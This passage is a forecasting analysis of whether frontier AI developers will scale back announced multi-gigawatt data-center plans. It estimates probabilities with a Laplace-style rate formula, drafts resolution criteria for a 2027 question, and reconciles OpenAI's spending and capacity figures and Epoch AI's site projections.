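The gigawatt totals are the least certain numbers here. They include 18 GW from OpenAI's chip agreements with NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, which leaves out the 8 GW of the NVIDIA deal that will go to the Ohio campus. More of those chips will probably go into other sites on the list and so be counted twice. Without that double counting, the strict total could be as low as 36 GW and the broad total as low as 42 GW. The totals also mix IT power with facility power, because developers don't always say which they mean.

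The NVIDIA case has no gigawatt figure, because only the investment is known to have shrunk.

The per-plan rate depends on how sites are grouped into plans. Epoch AI describes seven American Stargate sites, which the table groups into three plans: Abilene, the Oracle agreement and SoftBank's two sites. Counting all seven separately would raise the broad total to 21 plans and lower the rate that includes Abilene from 6 to 5 percent.

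### OpenAI's share

Both arguable cases are OpenAI's, so OpenAI accounts for all of the events or, if neither case counts, there are none. If both count, OpenAI looks much worse per developer-year, with two events in 1.93 years against none in 7.7 developer-years for Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI combined.

OpenAI's larger number of plans could explain most of that gap. It has seven of the 12 plans in the strict group and 10 of the 17 in the broad group. If two of the 17 plans were scaled back at random, both would be OpenAI's about one time in three. OpenAI also made the smaller retreats in Britain and Norway, which adds to the suspicion that it drops plans more readily. But the case tables don't list every small plan of the other four developers, so we can't compare developers fairly below 1 GW.

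### From a count to a probability

Forecasters have long used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of something from a short record. After S successes in N trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S+1)/(N+2). It works for surgery or coin tosses, where everyone agrees what a trial is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that it fails for events spread over time, because the answer depends on how the time is divided into trials. In the paper's example, a region has had no earthquake for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52 percent.

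Their solution is to drop trials and assume that events arrive at some unknown average rate. A forecaster begins with a vague opinion about the rate, called a prior, and updates it on what happened. The formula below uses a weak prior worth half an event. If k events happened in T years, the chance of at least one event in the next t years is:

1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + 0.5)

The fraction T/(T+t) is the share of the combined past and forecast period that has already passed. For a given number of past scale-backs, a larger share means a lower chance of another in the forecast period. The exponent is the number of past scale-backs plus the half event from the prior, so each additional one multiplies the chance of a year without a scale-back by T/(T+t).

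The formula comes out of four steps.

1. If events arrive independently at a rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt).
2. The chance of seeing k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT).
3. The half-event prior weights each possible rate by λ^(−0.5). Multiplying it by the expression in step 2 gives λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT), which is a gamma distribution, a standard curve for unknown rates.
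4. Averaging e^(−λt) over that curve gives (T/(T+t))^(k+0.5), the chance of no event. Subtracting it from 1 gives the answer.

The record covers 1.93 years, from 1 January 2025 to 5 December 2026. For the following year, T = 1.93 and t = 1, so T/(T+t) is 0.659. If the record contains no events, the chance of none in the following year is the square root of 0.659, or 0.81, so the chance of at least one is about 19 percent. That chance is 47 percent with one past event and 77 percent with three.

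Statisticians call the half-event version the Jeffreys prior. Sevilla and Erdil prefer to add a whole imaginary event, which gives 34 percent instead of 19 after a record with no events. They warn that their rule is too aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to think an event takes a long time. The same warning applies to the half-event formula, though less strongly. When k is zero, the estimate is above zero only because of the added half event, so the 19 percent reflects that assumption as much as the record.

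These estimates are very uncertain. With no events in 1.93 years, a 90 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.001 to 1 event a year. With one event, the interval is 0.09 to 2.0 a year, and with two, it is 0.3 to 2.9.

### The definition moves the answer more than the prior

Each row below changes what counts as a scale-back and leaves the period and the formula alone.

| What counts | Events | Chance in a year, half-event prior | Chance in a year, whole-event prior |
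|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 0 | 19% | 34% |
| Broad count with Abilene | 1 | 47% | 57% |
| Broad count with Abilene and NVIDIA | 2 | 65% | 71% |
| Any OpenAI retreat, whatever its size: Abilene, Britain, Norway | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Those three, plus delays at Prometheus and New Mexico | 5 | 90% | 92% |

Switching priors changes the estimate by at most 15 percentage points, and by much less once there are a few events to count. Going from the strict count to the loosest definition of a scale-back changes it by 71 points. Two people who disagree about whether a scale-back is likely in 2027 may therefore agree on every fact but define "scale-back" differently.

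### What distorts the rate

The formula treats the whole 1.93 years as time in which any plan could have been scaled back, but most of the plans didn't exist for most of that period. The next table therefore uses each plan's age as its exposure. The Wyoming campus's age runs from July 2026, when the county confirmed Google as the owner, and Hyperion's runs from Meta's announcement that the site would grow to 5 GW. The one year for xAI's Memphis cluster is an assumption.

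| Plan | GW | Starts from | Years to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Oracle | 4.5 | July 2025 | 1.4 |
| Meta: Hyperion | 5 | July 2025 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI: NVIDIA | 10, of which Ohio takes 8 | September 2025 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI: AMD | 6 | October 2025 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI: Broadcom | 10 | October 2025 | 1.1 |
| xAI: Memphis cluster | 2 | Assumed | 1.0 |
| OpenAI: Amazon | 2 | February 2026 | 0.8 |
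| Anthropic: Amazon | 5 | April 2026 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic: Google and Broadcom | 3.5 | April 2026 | 0.6 |
| Google: Wyoming | 2.7 | July 2026 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI: Georgia | 3.2 | July 2026 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI: Ohio | 8 | August 2026 | 0.3 |

The 12 plans have existed for a combined 10.3 or so plan-years without a scale-back, less than half the 23 there would be if all of them had existed since the start of 2025. The true rate is therefore probably higher than an estimate based on 23 plan-years would suggest. The total also doesn't show how old each plan is, which matters because trouble with power and loans tends to come after the first few months.

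All 12 plans continue into 2027, so next year holds 12 plan-years of exposure, more than the 10.3 accumulated so far. Using plan-years instead of calendar years in the formula (T = 10.3, t = 12) raises the chance of at least one strict scale-back from 19 to 32 percent, given no events so far. The 17 broad plans have about 18 plan-years behind them, which makes the chance of at least one broad scale-back 28 percent with no events so far, 63 percent with one and 81 percent with two. Plans announced during 2027 would raise these chances slightly.

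Using plan-years also avoids an error in the calendar version. Running that version separately for each of the five developers, including OpenAI and Meta, gives each a 19 percent chance, because none has had an event in 1.93 years. If those chances were independent, the group's chance would be 65 percent, which contradicts the 19 percent calculated for the group as a whole. The error comes from assigning half an event to each developer. A single half event should instead be spread over the group's 9.6 developer-years, which gives each developer a chance of about 5 percent a year.

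The record leaves out plans that developers drop without telling anyone. An estimate of how often developers give up capacity should therefore be higher than the recorded rate. But a forecast for a question that resolves on public confirmation should use the recorded rate unadjusted, because unannounced withdrawals in 2027 will be missed too. OpenAI, at least, has tended to respond to press reports of its retreats. It commented on the record in all three cases, Texas, Britain and Norway, though it denied having left Norway.

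The formula assumes that events are independent, and OpenAI's weren't. Reports of the three retreats came out between 6 March and 15 April 2026, a span of 40 days. Bisnow, a property news outlet, listed them together and noted that three executives with key roles in Stargate were leaving at the same time. Three events scattered at random over 1.93 years would fall within 40 days of each other only about 1 percent of the time. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for a common cause, because the cluster is what drew attention to the dates.

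If a single squeeze on OpenAI's spending caused all three scale-backs, they count as one episode, and the estimated chance of another in the next year falls from 77 to 47 percent. Clustering therefore makes a year with at least one scale-back less likely, but it makes several more likely in any year that has one. It also means that a period without scale-backs when credit was easy to get is weak evidence about a year when lenders cut back.

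The recorded rate of scale-backs is too low because the plans are recent, their number is growing, and some scale-backs go unannounced. Scale-backs also cluster, which makes a forecast based on that rate too high. The effects of the plans' age and growing number are large enough to measure, so estimates should correct for them first.

### What forecasting sites have asked

No established forecasting site appears to have posted a question on whether a frontier developer will scale back a multi-gigawatt plan. Several have posted questions on related subjects, and the wording of those questions is more useful than the forecasts.

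Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) asks the public to forecast the size of the largest American data center planned for completion by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's data will determine the answer on 18 December 2026. At launch, each of the six ranges stood at 16.67 percent, an even split that reflects no forecasts.

The title uses the word "announced," but Epoch AI's database generally leaves out sites where construction hasn't started. A forecaster who read only the title might pick the top range, 6,000 MW or more, because OpenAI has leased 8 GW in Ohio. The largest site at launch was Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Fairwater is about a third lower, at 2,263 MW, but that figure is IT power, the measure Epoch AI uses for its public ranking. The site's facility power would be between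 2,700 and 3,200 MW, so if the older figure was facility power, most of the apparent cut disappears. Because the lowest range ends at 3,000 MW, the choice of measure could determine which range is correct.

Polymarket is a site where people trade contracts on events, and a contract's price works as a probability. Its contract *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2025) pays out if "a bill" suspending approvals "anywhere in the United States" becomes law by the end of 2026. The price was 25.5 percent in March 2026, according to PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2026), and 93 percent on Polymarket by May. The rules leave unclear whether a county ordinance counts as a bill, which matters a great deal because towns are passing restrictions and states mostly aren't.

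Kalshi, an American exchange for similar contracts, worded its version differently. According to CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026), Kalshi's contract requires a statewide moratorium, pause or ban that "has become law." New York's pause in July came from the governor's order, not a bill, so the two sites' contracts could settle in opposite ways on the same event. In early June, the displayed price was 54 percent, although buyers were offering 47 and sellers were asking 52, and a day's trading came to ten cents.

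Sites do disagree in this way. The law firm Steptoe describes one dispute in *It's Not on the House*. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words without a microphone. Polymarket decided this was a performance, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. Kalshi's market had more than $47.3 million in trades.

An early prediction-market price can mean very little. Polymarket's *Will Kevin O'Leary's Utah Data Center project break ground in 2026?* (2026) covers Stratos, a gas-powered campus in Box Elder County that the investor Kevin O'Leary is backing. On the day the market opened in June, with no money traded, the site displayed both 45 and 32 percent. Polymarket's Hindi version translated "break ground" as a phrase meaning "break apart," so a Hindi reader relying on the title would have bet the wrong way.

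The English rules are fairly clear because they accept grading or site clearing as a start, but they don't measure scale-backs. O'Leary had already agreed to cut the site from about 40,000 acres to 20,000, and the question could still resolve Yes. By autumn the plans were moving ahead despite three lawsuits, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead though debate has*.

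Two questions on Manifold, where people bet play money, are better models. *Will AI-linked nuclear power deals total 15 GW by EOY2026?* counts only legally binding contracts with named parties, and excludes letters of intent. Its probability was 39 percent in May. *In 2024, will OpenAI/Microsoft confirm plans to build a supercomputer* required official confirmation by the end of 2024 of something like the rumored $100 billion Stargate. It resolved No on 1 January, three weeks before OpenAI announced Stargate.

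### A question for 2027

A question based on the strict count could read: "Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI confirm, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, that it has withdrawn an announced plan of 2 GW or more, paused it with no new date, or cut it by at least 25 percent?"

1. The 12 plans in the table of ages qualify, at the sizes given there. So does any plan of at least 2 GW that one of the five developers announces before the change. The size must be a firm figure, and the developer must be the named user.
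2. A cut runs from the highest firm figure, and both figures must use the same measure, IT or facility power. Assigning part of a chip agreement to a named site is not a cut.
3. Confirmation means a press release, a regulatory filing or an on-the-record statement from the developer or its parent company. A partner's statement, an anonymous report or a screenshot is not enough.
4. A later date, a new builder or lender, and a lower company-wide target don't count. Neither does capacity that the developer says it has placed at another site.
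5. A pause counts only if the developer has set no new date for the same capacity by 31 December 2027.
6. The first confirmation must come in 2027. The resolver decides on 31 January 2028, and an ambiguous statement resolves No.

These hypothetical outcomes show how the rules apply. If OpenAI says that the Ohio campus will stop at 4.25 GW, the answer is Yes. If it says that the last 3.75 GW will arrive two years late, the answer is No. If Oracle says that the New Mexico campus will be smaller, the answer is No unless OpenAI confirms that the 4.5 GW agreement has shrunk by at least 1.1 GW.

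### Working out the probability

The starting point is the 32 percent from the plan-year version of the formula, or about 5 percent per plan per year. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the assumed half event, so outside evidence should carry a lot of weight.

Wider lists of data centers suggest that builders cancel 1 to 6 percent of projects a year. For 12 plans, those rates give an 11 to 52 percent chance of at least one cancellation. The lists include many speculators, which is a reason to use a lower rate. SemiAnalysis says that American requests for large power connections have grown from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to more than a terawatt, the vast majority of them highly speculative. But the lists leave out partial cuts, which are more likely than total abandonment at a campus that opens in phases, so including them raises the rate. Counting only scale-backs that the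 developer itself confirms lowers it again. A rate of 2.5 percent per plan is a fair compromise, and it gives a 26 percent chance of at least one scale-back among the 12 plans.

The current causes of scale-backs mostly affect OpenAI. Its revenue is about 20 percent below its goal, lenders want high interest to finance one of its sites, and it plans large campuses in two states whose incoming governors have promised pauses. Most of Anthropic's commitments require it to pay, and Meta's first 2 GW at Hyperion is well into construction. Raising the chance of a scale-back to 4 percent for each of OpenAI's seven plans and lowering it to 1.5 percent for each of the other five gives a 30 percent chance that at least one of the twelve is scaled back.

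That calculation still treats the 12 plans as independent, but the chip agreements overlap with the sites, and one squeeze on OpenAI could affect several plans at once. Strong demand for computing also makes it easier for a developer to describe a lost site as capacity moved elsewhere, which the rules exclude. These points lower the forecast to about 25 percent.

A reasonable range is 10 to 45 percent, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 1 to 5 percent per plan per year. If no scale-back has happened by 1 July 2027, the forecast should fall to about 13 percent, because half the forecast period will have passed.

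The estimate for the same question under the broad count is about 50 percent, with a range of 30 to 70. The plan-year version gives 49 percent if the Abilene expansion counts as half an event, to reflect the doubt about it. OpenAI's troubles raise the estimate, and the other developers' healthier position lowers it by about as much. The broad count also accepts a good press report that the developer doesn't deny, so the question could resolve within days of a story like the one about Abilene.

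### One named campus

Based on the strict record, a single plan has about a 4.5 percent chance of being scaled back in a year. The Ohio campus is a useful test because it is OpenAI's largest site and only part of it looks secure. The test would be whether OpenAI confirms during 2027 that it has withdrawn from the campus, paused it with no new date, or reduced its 8 GW to 6 GW or less.

A scale-back is more likely because NVIDIA's guarantee covers only the first 4.25 GW, the later phases need new power plants, and Ohio's next governor has promised a pause on large data centers. OpenAI may also doubt by the end of 2027 that it can afford the whole campus.

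The timetable makes a scale-back next year less likely. The first 800 MW isn't due until 2028 and construction runs until 2032, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide about the last phases next year. It starts paying only when capacity is ready, so giving up those phases early would save it little cash. NVIDIA also has an interest in the project continuing because, according to HotHardware, it has invested $1.5 billion in the builder, SB Energy.

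The Ohio plan seems to have about a 5 percent chance of being cut, with a range of 2 to 12 percent. That is a fifth of the 25 percent chance that at least one plan is cut, even though Ohio is riskier than most. An average plan has a 2.5 percent chance, or a tenth of that 25 percent. Both gaps will widen as developers announce more plans, because each new plan raises the chance that at least one is cut without raising the chance that Ohio is.

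### Common errors

- **Counting a delay.** Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it moved its date for 600 MW at Abilene from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. The planned size stayed the same. These were also changes to an outside estimate, so they don't show when OpenAI or Oracle changed a schedule, if either did.
- **Resolving on a rumor.** Within hours of the first report on Abilene, according to Tom's Hardware, outlets and social accounts had boiled it down to the word "canceled." A careful resolver would have ignored them, and the fake confirmation that followed, until OpenAI confirmed the change on the record.
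- **Trusting a headline's verb.** Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, describes a smaller guarantee for Ohio. The campus stayed at 8 GW.
- **Starting the clock at the first event.** Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event when it sets the start of the period. Someone who counts from the Abilene report in March 2026 has a record of only nine months. Including all three OpenAI retreats then gives a 95 percent chance of another within a year, and leaving out the first gives 88 percent. The full record gives 77 percent.
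- **Using the wrong announcement date.** FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) forecast 2.2 GW in operation by the end of 2027. It reasoned that five new American sites dated from May 2026, leaving 19 months to build them. OpenAI had named those sites, including Shackelford and Milam, in September 2025. The eight extra months weaken the argument for a low figure.
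- **Setting growth against a cut.** In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported the milestone alongside the three retreats. A rising total doesn't cancel a scale-back at one site, and a scale-back at one site doesn't mean that the total fell.
- **Reading a thin market as a forecast.** On Cascade, a small trading site, a question about power shortages delaying data centers stood at 100 percent after two purchases worth $35.
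- **Giving one campus the odds of the whole list.** A 25 percent chance that some developer cuts some plan is compatible with a 98 percent chance that Hyperion gets through the year intact.

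## Weighing an announced project against later roadmaps

A plan that isn't scaled back can still deliver nothing by a forecast's target date. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in early 2028, so the project could keep its full planned size through 2027 with no computers running. Forecasts of running capacity therefore need their own method. The usual difficulty is that an old announcement about one site and a newer company-wide roadmap imply different totals, and the newer figure isn't always the better one.

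### Comparing two statements

The order of these steps matters, because many disagreements disappear at the first one.

1. Check that both statements have the same scope, end date, unit and meaning of capacity. The scope may be one site, one country or the whole company. The unit may be IT power, facility power, construction cost or spending. "Capacity" may mean capacity that the company has identified, contracted, started building or switched on. If any of these differ, convert one statement to match the other, or keep both.
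2. Rank the statements by how binding they are. A contract under which the company must pay ranks above a press release, and so does a securities filing that exposes it to lawsuits if the contents are false. A press release ranks above an anonymous account of an internal projection.
3. Separate changes at one site from changes in the total. OpenAI gave up about 600 MW at Abilene in the same spring that it added more than 3 GW of contracts elsewhere.
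4. Let the newer statement replace the older one only where both cover the same thing and the newer is at least as binding. If it is less binding, move the estimate part of the way.

Reported costs for a project can differ even when its plans haven't changed, as they did for OpenAI's Georgia campus. In July 2026, *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026) put the cost at $20 billion. The same week, *OpenAI* (Insider.gr), a Greek account of a Bloomberg story, put it above $30 billion. The lower figure is the minimum OpenAI promised to invest in return for local tax incentives, while the higher one is OpenAI executive Sachin Katti's estimate for the full 3.2 GW. Anyone who treated the lower figure as a correction would have wrongly recorded a cut of a third.

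### OpenAI's three spending figures

OpenAI's spending figure fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in about three months, then rose to $750 billion. The first figure has a different end date and meaning from the other two.

| Figure | Period | What it covers | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion, November 2025 | Eight years, to about 2033 | Commitments | Mixed: signed contracts and looser agreements |
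| $600 billion, February 2026 | Through 2030 | Total spending on computing | A projection, from an unnamed source |
| $750 billion, July 2026 | Through 2030 | Spending on computing power | A projection, from an unnamed source |

The February figure comes from a Reuters story, published in The Manila Times as *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), when OpenAI was preparing to go public. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint as *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, attributes the July increase to new agreements with cloud companies.

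To compare the figures, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the $1.4 trillion would fall before 2031. If OpenAI spent the same amount every year from 2026 to 2033, the first five years would account for five-eighths of the total, or $875 billion. If spending grew by a fraction g each year, the share falling in the first five years would be:

((1 + g)^5 − 1) / ((1 + g)^8 − 1)

| Yearly growth in spending | Part of the $1.4 trillion due by 2030 | February's $600 billion compared with that | July's $750 billion compared with that |
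|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $875 billion | 31% lower | 14% lower |
| 10% | $747 billion | 20% lower | About the same |
| 20% | $631 billion | 5% lower | 19% higher |
| 30% | $531 billion | 13% higher | 41% higher |

At 23 percent growth, which is slow for OpenAI, the February figure matches the November one exactly. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) describes a company graphic that shows OpenAI's available computing rising from about 0.2 GW in 2023 to about 1.9 GW in 2025. Capacity and spending don't rise at the same rate, but a flat budget after growth like that is hard to believe. So at most about $275 billion of the $800 billion drop was a real cut, and possibly none of it was. By July the largest possible cut had shrunk to $125 billion.

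OpenAI's contracts support the same conclusion. When Altman posted the total, OpenAI had four large cloud contracts worth about $610 billion: roughly $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. The investor Tunguz added up OpenAI's commitments contract by contract and reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. Most of the remaining $540 billion would be for hardware under the chip agreements, one of which was only a letter of intent. Chip orders that were not yet firm were the easiest part to leave out of a projection.

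Amazon's contract has since grown to $138 billion over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张's article *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The four contracts now total about $710 billion, more than the February target. OpenAI could still meet that target without breaking any of the contracts, because some payments fall after 2030. Oracle expects its revenue from OpenAI to start in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so about a fifth of a five-year contract would fall in 2031. Microsoft's contract has no published timetable.

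OpenAI's gigawatt target doesn't seem to have fallen along with its spending figure. Its executives estimated that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. At that price, the November figure of $1.4 trillion would build 28 GW. In April 2026, two months after the supposed cut, a company graphic showed a target of 30 GW by 2030. One explanation is that the November figure covered everything that had to be built, including what partners would finance, while the later figures cover only OpenAI's own bills.

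Whether $750 billion could pay for 30 GW by the end of 2030 depends on when the capacity opens. If capacity rose in a straight line from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, OpenAI would use about 80 gigawatt-years and could pay only $9.4 billion for each. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, so landlords would make almost no profit. If capacity instead grew by the same percentage each year, OpenAI would use about 51 gigawatt-years and could pay $14.7 billion for each, close to the $16 billion in recent deals. But about 20 GW of the 30 would then have to open in 2029 and 2030.

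### Ten gigawatts contracted

The 10 GW that OpenAI had secured by April 2026 is capacity under signed contracts, while the 824 MW running at Abilene in November is machines with power at a single site, so the two figures are consistent.

Even two of OpenAI's own figures from April have to be reconciled. On 23 April, Converge Digest reported "more than 8GW already identified" toward the 10 GW commitment. Six days later, OpenAI said it had passed 10 GW. The gap is about the size of the 2 GW Amazon contract, so the earlier figure may have left that contract out. If so, OpenAI's contracted capacity hardly changed that week.

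OpenAI has far more computing capacity than Abilene alone provides, since it rents from several cloud companies. It had 1.9 GW in 2025, and Abilene's growth in 2026 adds about 0.6 GW, for a total of about 2.5 GW, or roughly a quarter of the contracted 10 GW. This estimate of what was running by late 2026 is reasonable but low, since Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave will have added more during the year. Some of the running capacity may be outside the United States.

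The rest depends largely on sites that had no machines running in April. Epoch AI then listed seven American Stargate campuses with a combined 9.6 GW of planned facility power:

| Site | Planned facility power | Epoch AI's projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026, after a correction |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 |
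| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

Five of the seven have the same completion date, the end of 2028, probably for lack of detailed schedules. The seven total about 7 GW of IT power. A forecaster who treated the 10 GW as running capacity would be about two years early even if every builder kept to these dates.

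### Roadmaps, contracts or construction

People who follow these projects disagree about which kind of evidence deserves the most trust.

One argument for relying on the latest roadmap is that only the developer can see its sales, unsigned negotiations, chip orders and unnamed sites. When it drops one site for another, as OpenAI did after Abilene, the roadmap already includes the replacement and an old site list does not. Outsiders also have incomplete data. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent by September. Satellite images are of little use for judging capacity in 2030, because construction has not started at many of the sites that will matter then.

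Those who favor contracts and securities filings as evidence reply that a company loses nothing if its roadmap proves wrong, while lawyers and lenders with their own money at risk vet leases and loans. These documents can also include details that a roadmap chart lacks. Epoch AI used loan documents to divide Anthropic's project with Fluidstack into five sites of 378, 207, 168, 245 and 430 MW, and to establish who pays if a tenant defaults. At the Lake Mariner site in New York, the builder, TeraWulf, has promised to fund completion, and Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying.

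The third camp trusts permits and satellite images, because a company can sign a deal for 10 GW without starting construction. A large data center needs cooling equipment that is visible from above, and a power plant needs a public permit. Epoch AI allows about 150 days from a finished roof to the first running machines, and longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place. An analyst can therefore rule out some promised opening dates months ahead.

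The Abilene expansion is a good test because it had all three kinds of evidence, and the contract was the best guide to who would get the capacity. OpenAI's September 2025 roadmap included the extra 600 MW. Epoch AI's record of the expansion land starts that November, and its database generally adds sites only after construction begins, so images would have supported the roadmap. But nobody had signed the lease. OpenAI left in March, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the user.

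Construction was the best guide to progress at SoftBank's two sites. SoftBank expected Lordstown to open in 2026, but in April 2026 the site was only cleared land beside a factory for data-center equipment. At Milam, one building had steel framing and a partial roof. Regulatory filings gave a date of October 2026 for that building, which accounts for only a fraction of the planned 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's projected date for the full Milam site is more than a year and a half after OpenAI's target of March 2027.

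In New Mexico, permits were a better guide to the project's progress than buildings or statements to investors. The halls were nearly complete by autumn, but the power plant still had no air permit.

Images have also misled Epoch AI twice about what was inside a building. On 17 April, it estimated that Abilene had 0.6 GW of facility power running. Five days later, it cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW after Oracle implied in a post that only 200 MW was operational. In the same month, an industry expert told it that one of Prometheus's tents and five older buildings weren't part of the AI cluster, so it lowered its estimate of the site's final computing power from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

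These cases suggest using each kind of evidence for a different question. Contracts are the best guide to how much capacity a developer will get and who bears the loss. Permits and images are the best guide to whether a site will open in the next year or so. Roadmaps are the only source for sites that nobody has named yet, so they should carry more weight for 2030 than for 2027, but less than they would if developers faced a penalty for missing them. A contract that lets the tenant pay only on delivery, as in Ohio, gives no reason to expect delivery on time.

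### Checking Epoch AI's earlier projections

Epoch AI's projections are the best public record of expected dates, and enough of those dates have passed to measure the errors. None of the five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW by July 2026 did so in its projected month.

| Site | Projected month | Passed 1 GW | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 months |
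| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | By early November 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by late November | At least 6 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not by late November | At least 8 months |

The range for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's dated estimates. On 6 April the site had about twice its January computing power. That would put its IT power near 480 MW, well short of 1 GW for the facility.

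The same projections included Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. Epoch AI expected the campus's first phase in March 2026, and its later data lists machines there by 16 April. The completion date, which was further off, has slipped by more than half a year.

In a second batch of projections, from June 2026, Epoch AI expected six sites to have computing power equal to at least 740,000 H100 chips by mid-November. By late November, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta were at or above their projected levels, according to Epoch AI. Prometheus had 770,000 instead of 1 million. A QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was projected to reach 990,000 on 15 November, but it isn't among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 769,000.

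A success rate of four out of six within five months is good for this field, but Epoch AI supplied both the projections and the results. A site's "current" figure can also be an estimate, as the April correction at Abilene showed. Epoch AI puts its uncertainty at three months either way for record-setting sites and six months for others, and says delays are more likely than early openings. The five late sites suggest that forecasters should move Epoch AI's dates several months later.

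### The growth trend

Epoch AI also tracks the largest single site at any given time. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Power has grown about 2.3 times a year and computing capacity about 3.3 times, so work per watt has risen about 1.4 times a year. A developer that cut a site's gigawatts by 30 percent and filled it with chips a year newer would end up with about the same computing capacity.

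The past trend, in which the capacity of the largest site doubled every ten months, is a poor forecast for any particular date. The largest site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW. On the trend, the record would reach about 4,200 MW by May 2028, but Epoch AI projects that the largest site then will be Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. At that rate the record would take about 21 months to double, which is less than half the past pace.

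The site list deserves more trust than the trend for 2028, because a 4 GW campus opening in 18 months would already be a huge construction site, and Epoch AI has looked for one. The trend for computing power is also uncertain, with yearly growth ranging from 2.3 to 5.1 times when Epoch AI repeatedly varied its data to reflect measurement error.

The trend can at least show whether a plan for the 2030s is outlandish. At the past pace, the record would reach 8 GW in early 2029, and at the slower pace, in mid-2031. OpenAI's Ohio campus isn't due to reach 8 GW until 2032, so its schedule is ambitious but slower than both projections.

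### Expected gigawatts from Ohio and Georgia

The Ohio and Georgia campuses are the two largest sites in OpenAI's plans with no finished part. Their announced sizes can't be added directly because Ohio's 8 GW is IT power and Georgia's 3.2 GW is utility power. If utility power is about 1.3 times IT power, Georgia would have 2.5 GW of IT power, for a total of 10.5 GW.

Both campuses will open in phases through 2032, but OpenAI hasn't published a full schedule for either. Ohio's first 800 MW is due in 2028. At an even pace after that, the campus would reach about 4.4 GW by the end of 2030. That is close to the 4.25 GW that NVIDIA's guarantee covers, so the calculation below places the guaranteed part before 2031 and the rest after. For Georgia, Insider.gr reports "hundreds of megawatts" from 2028. The calculation assumes 0.3 GW of IT power that year and an even pace afterward.

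Each stage gets a chance of completion and a delay. Both are judgments, based on this evidence:

- **Ohio, first 0.8 GW.** This stage can largely use existing grid equipment. Federal agencies aim to finish key reviews in late December 2026, but in July the state found that a water-quality application was incomplete, according to Data Center Frontier.
- **Ohio, next 3.45 GW.** These buildings need new power plants and a transmission line of about 50 miles, both of which require state approval. The only gas plant now moving through permitting would generate about 2 GW, enough for roughly 1.6 GW of computing. Its first units are due in the third quarter of 2028.
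- **Ohio, last 3.75 GW.** This part has no guarantee yet, and its power supply is the least certain.
- **Georgia.** OpenAI has bought the land, which already has industrial zoning, and has paid Georgia Power to reserve electricity. The power agreement runs for 25 years, according to CBS News' *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia*. But OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists phasing, design and financing as unfinished, and in July the company was still choosing a builder.

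The delays are longer than Epoch AI projected because crews had already done much of the work at those sites, and because both states may soon pause large data centers.

The calculation treats each stage's capacity as arriving evenly over its planned period, then moves that period later by the delay. Expected capacity on a given date is the stage's size, times its chance of completion, times the share of the delayed period that has passed. For example, Ohio's second stage is planned for 2029 and 2030. A one-year delay moves it to 2030 and 2031, so half the delayed period will have passed by the end of 2030, and expected capacity on that date is 3.45 × 0.70 × 0.5 = 1.21 GW.

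| Stage | IT power | Planned period | Chance of completion | Delay | Expected by end of 2028 | Expected by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, first | 0.8 GW | 2028 | 90% | 6 months | 0.36 GW | 0.72 GW |
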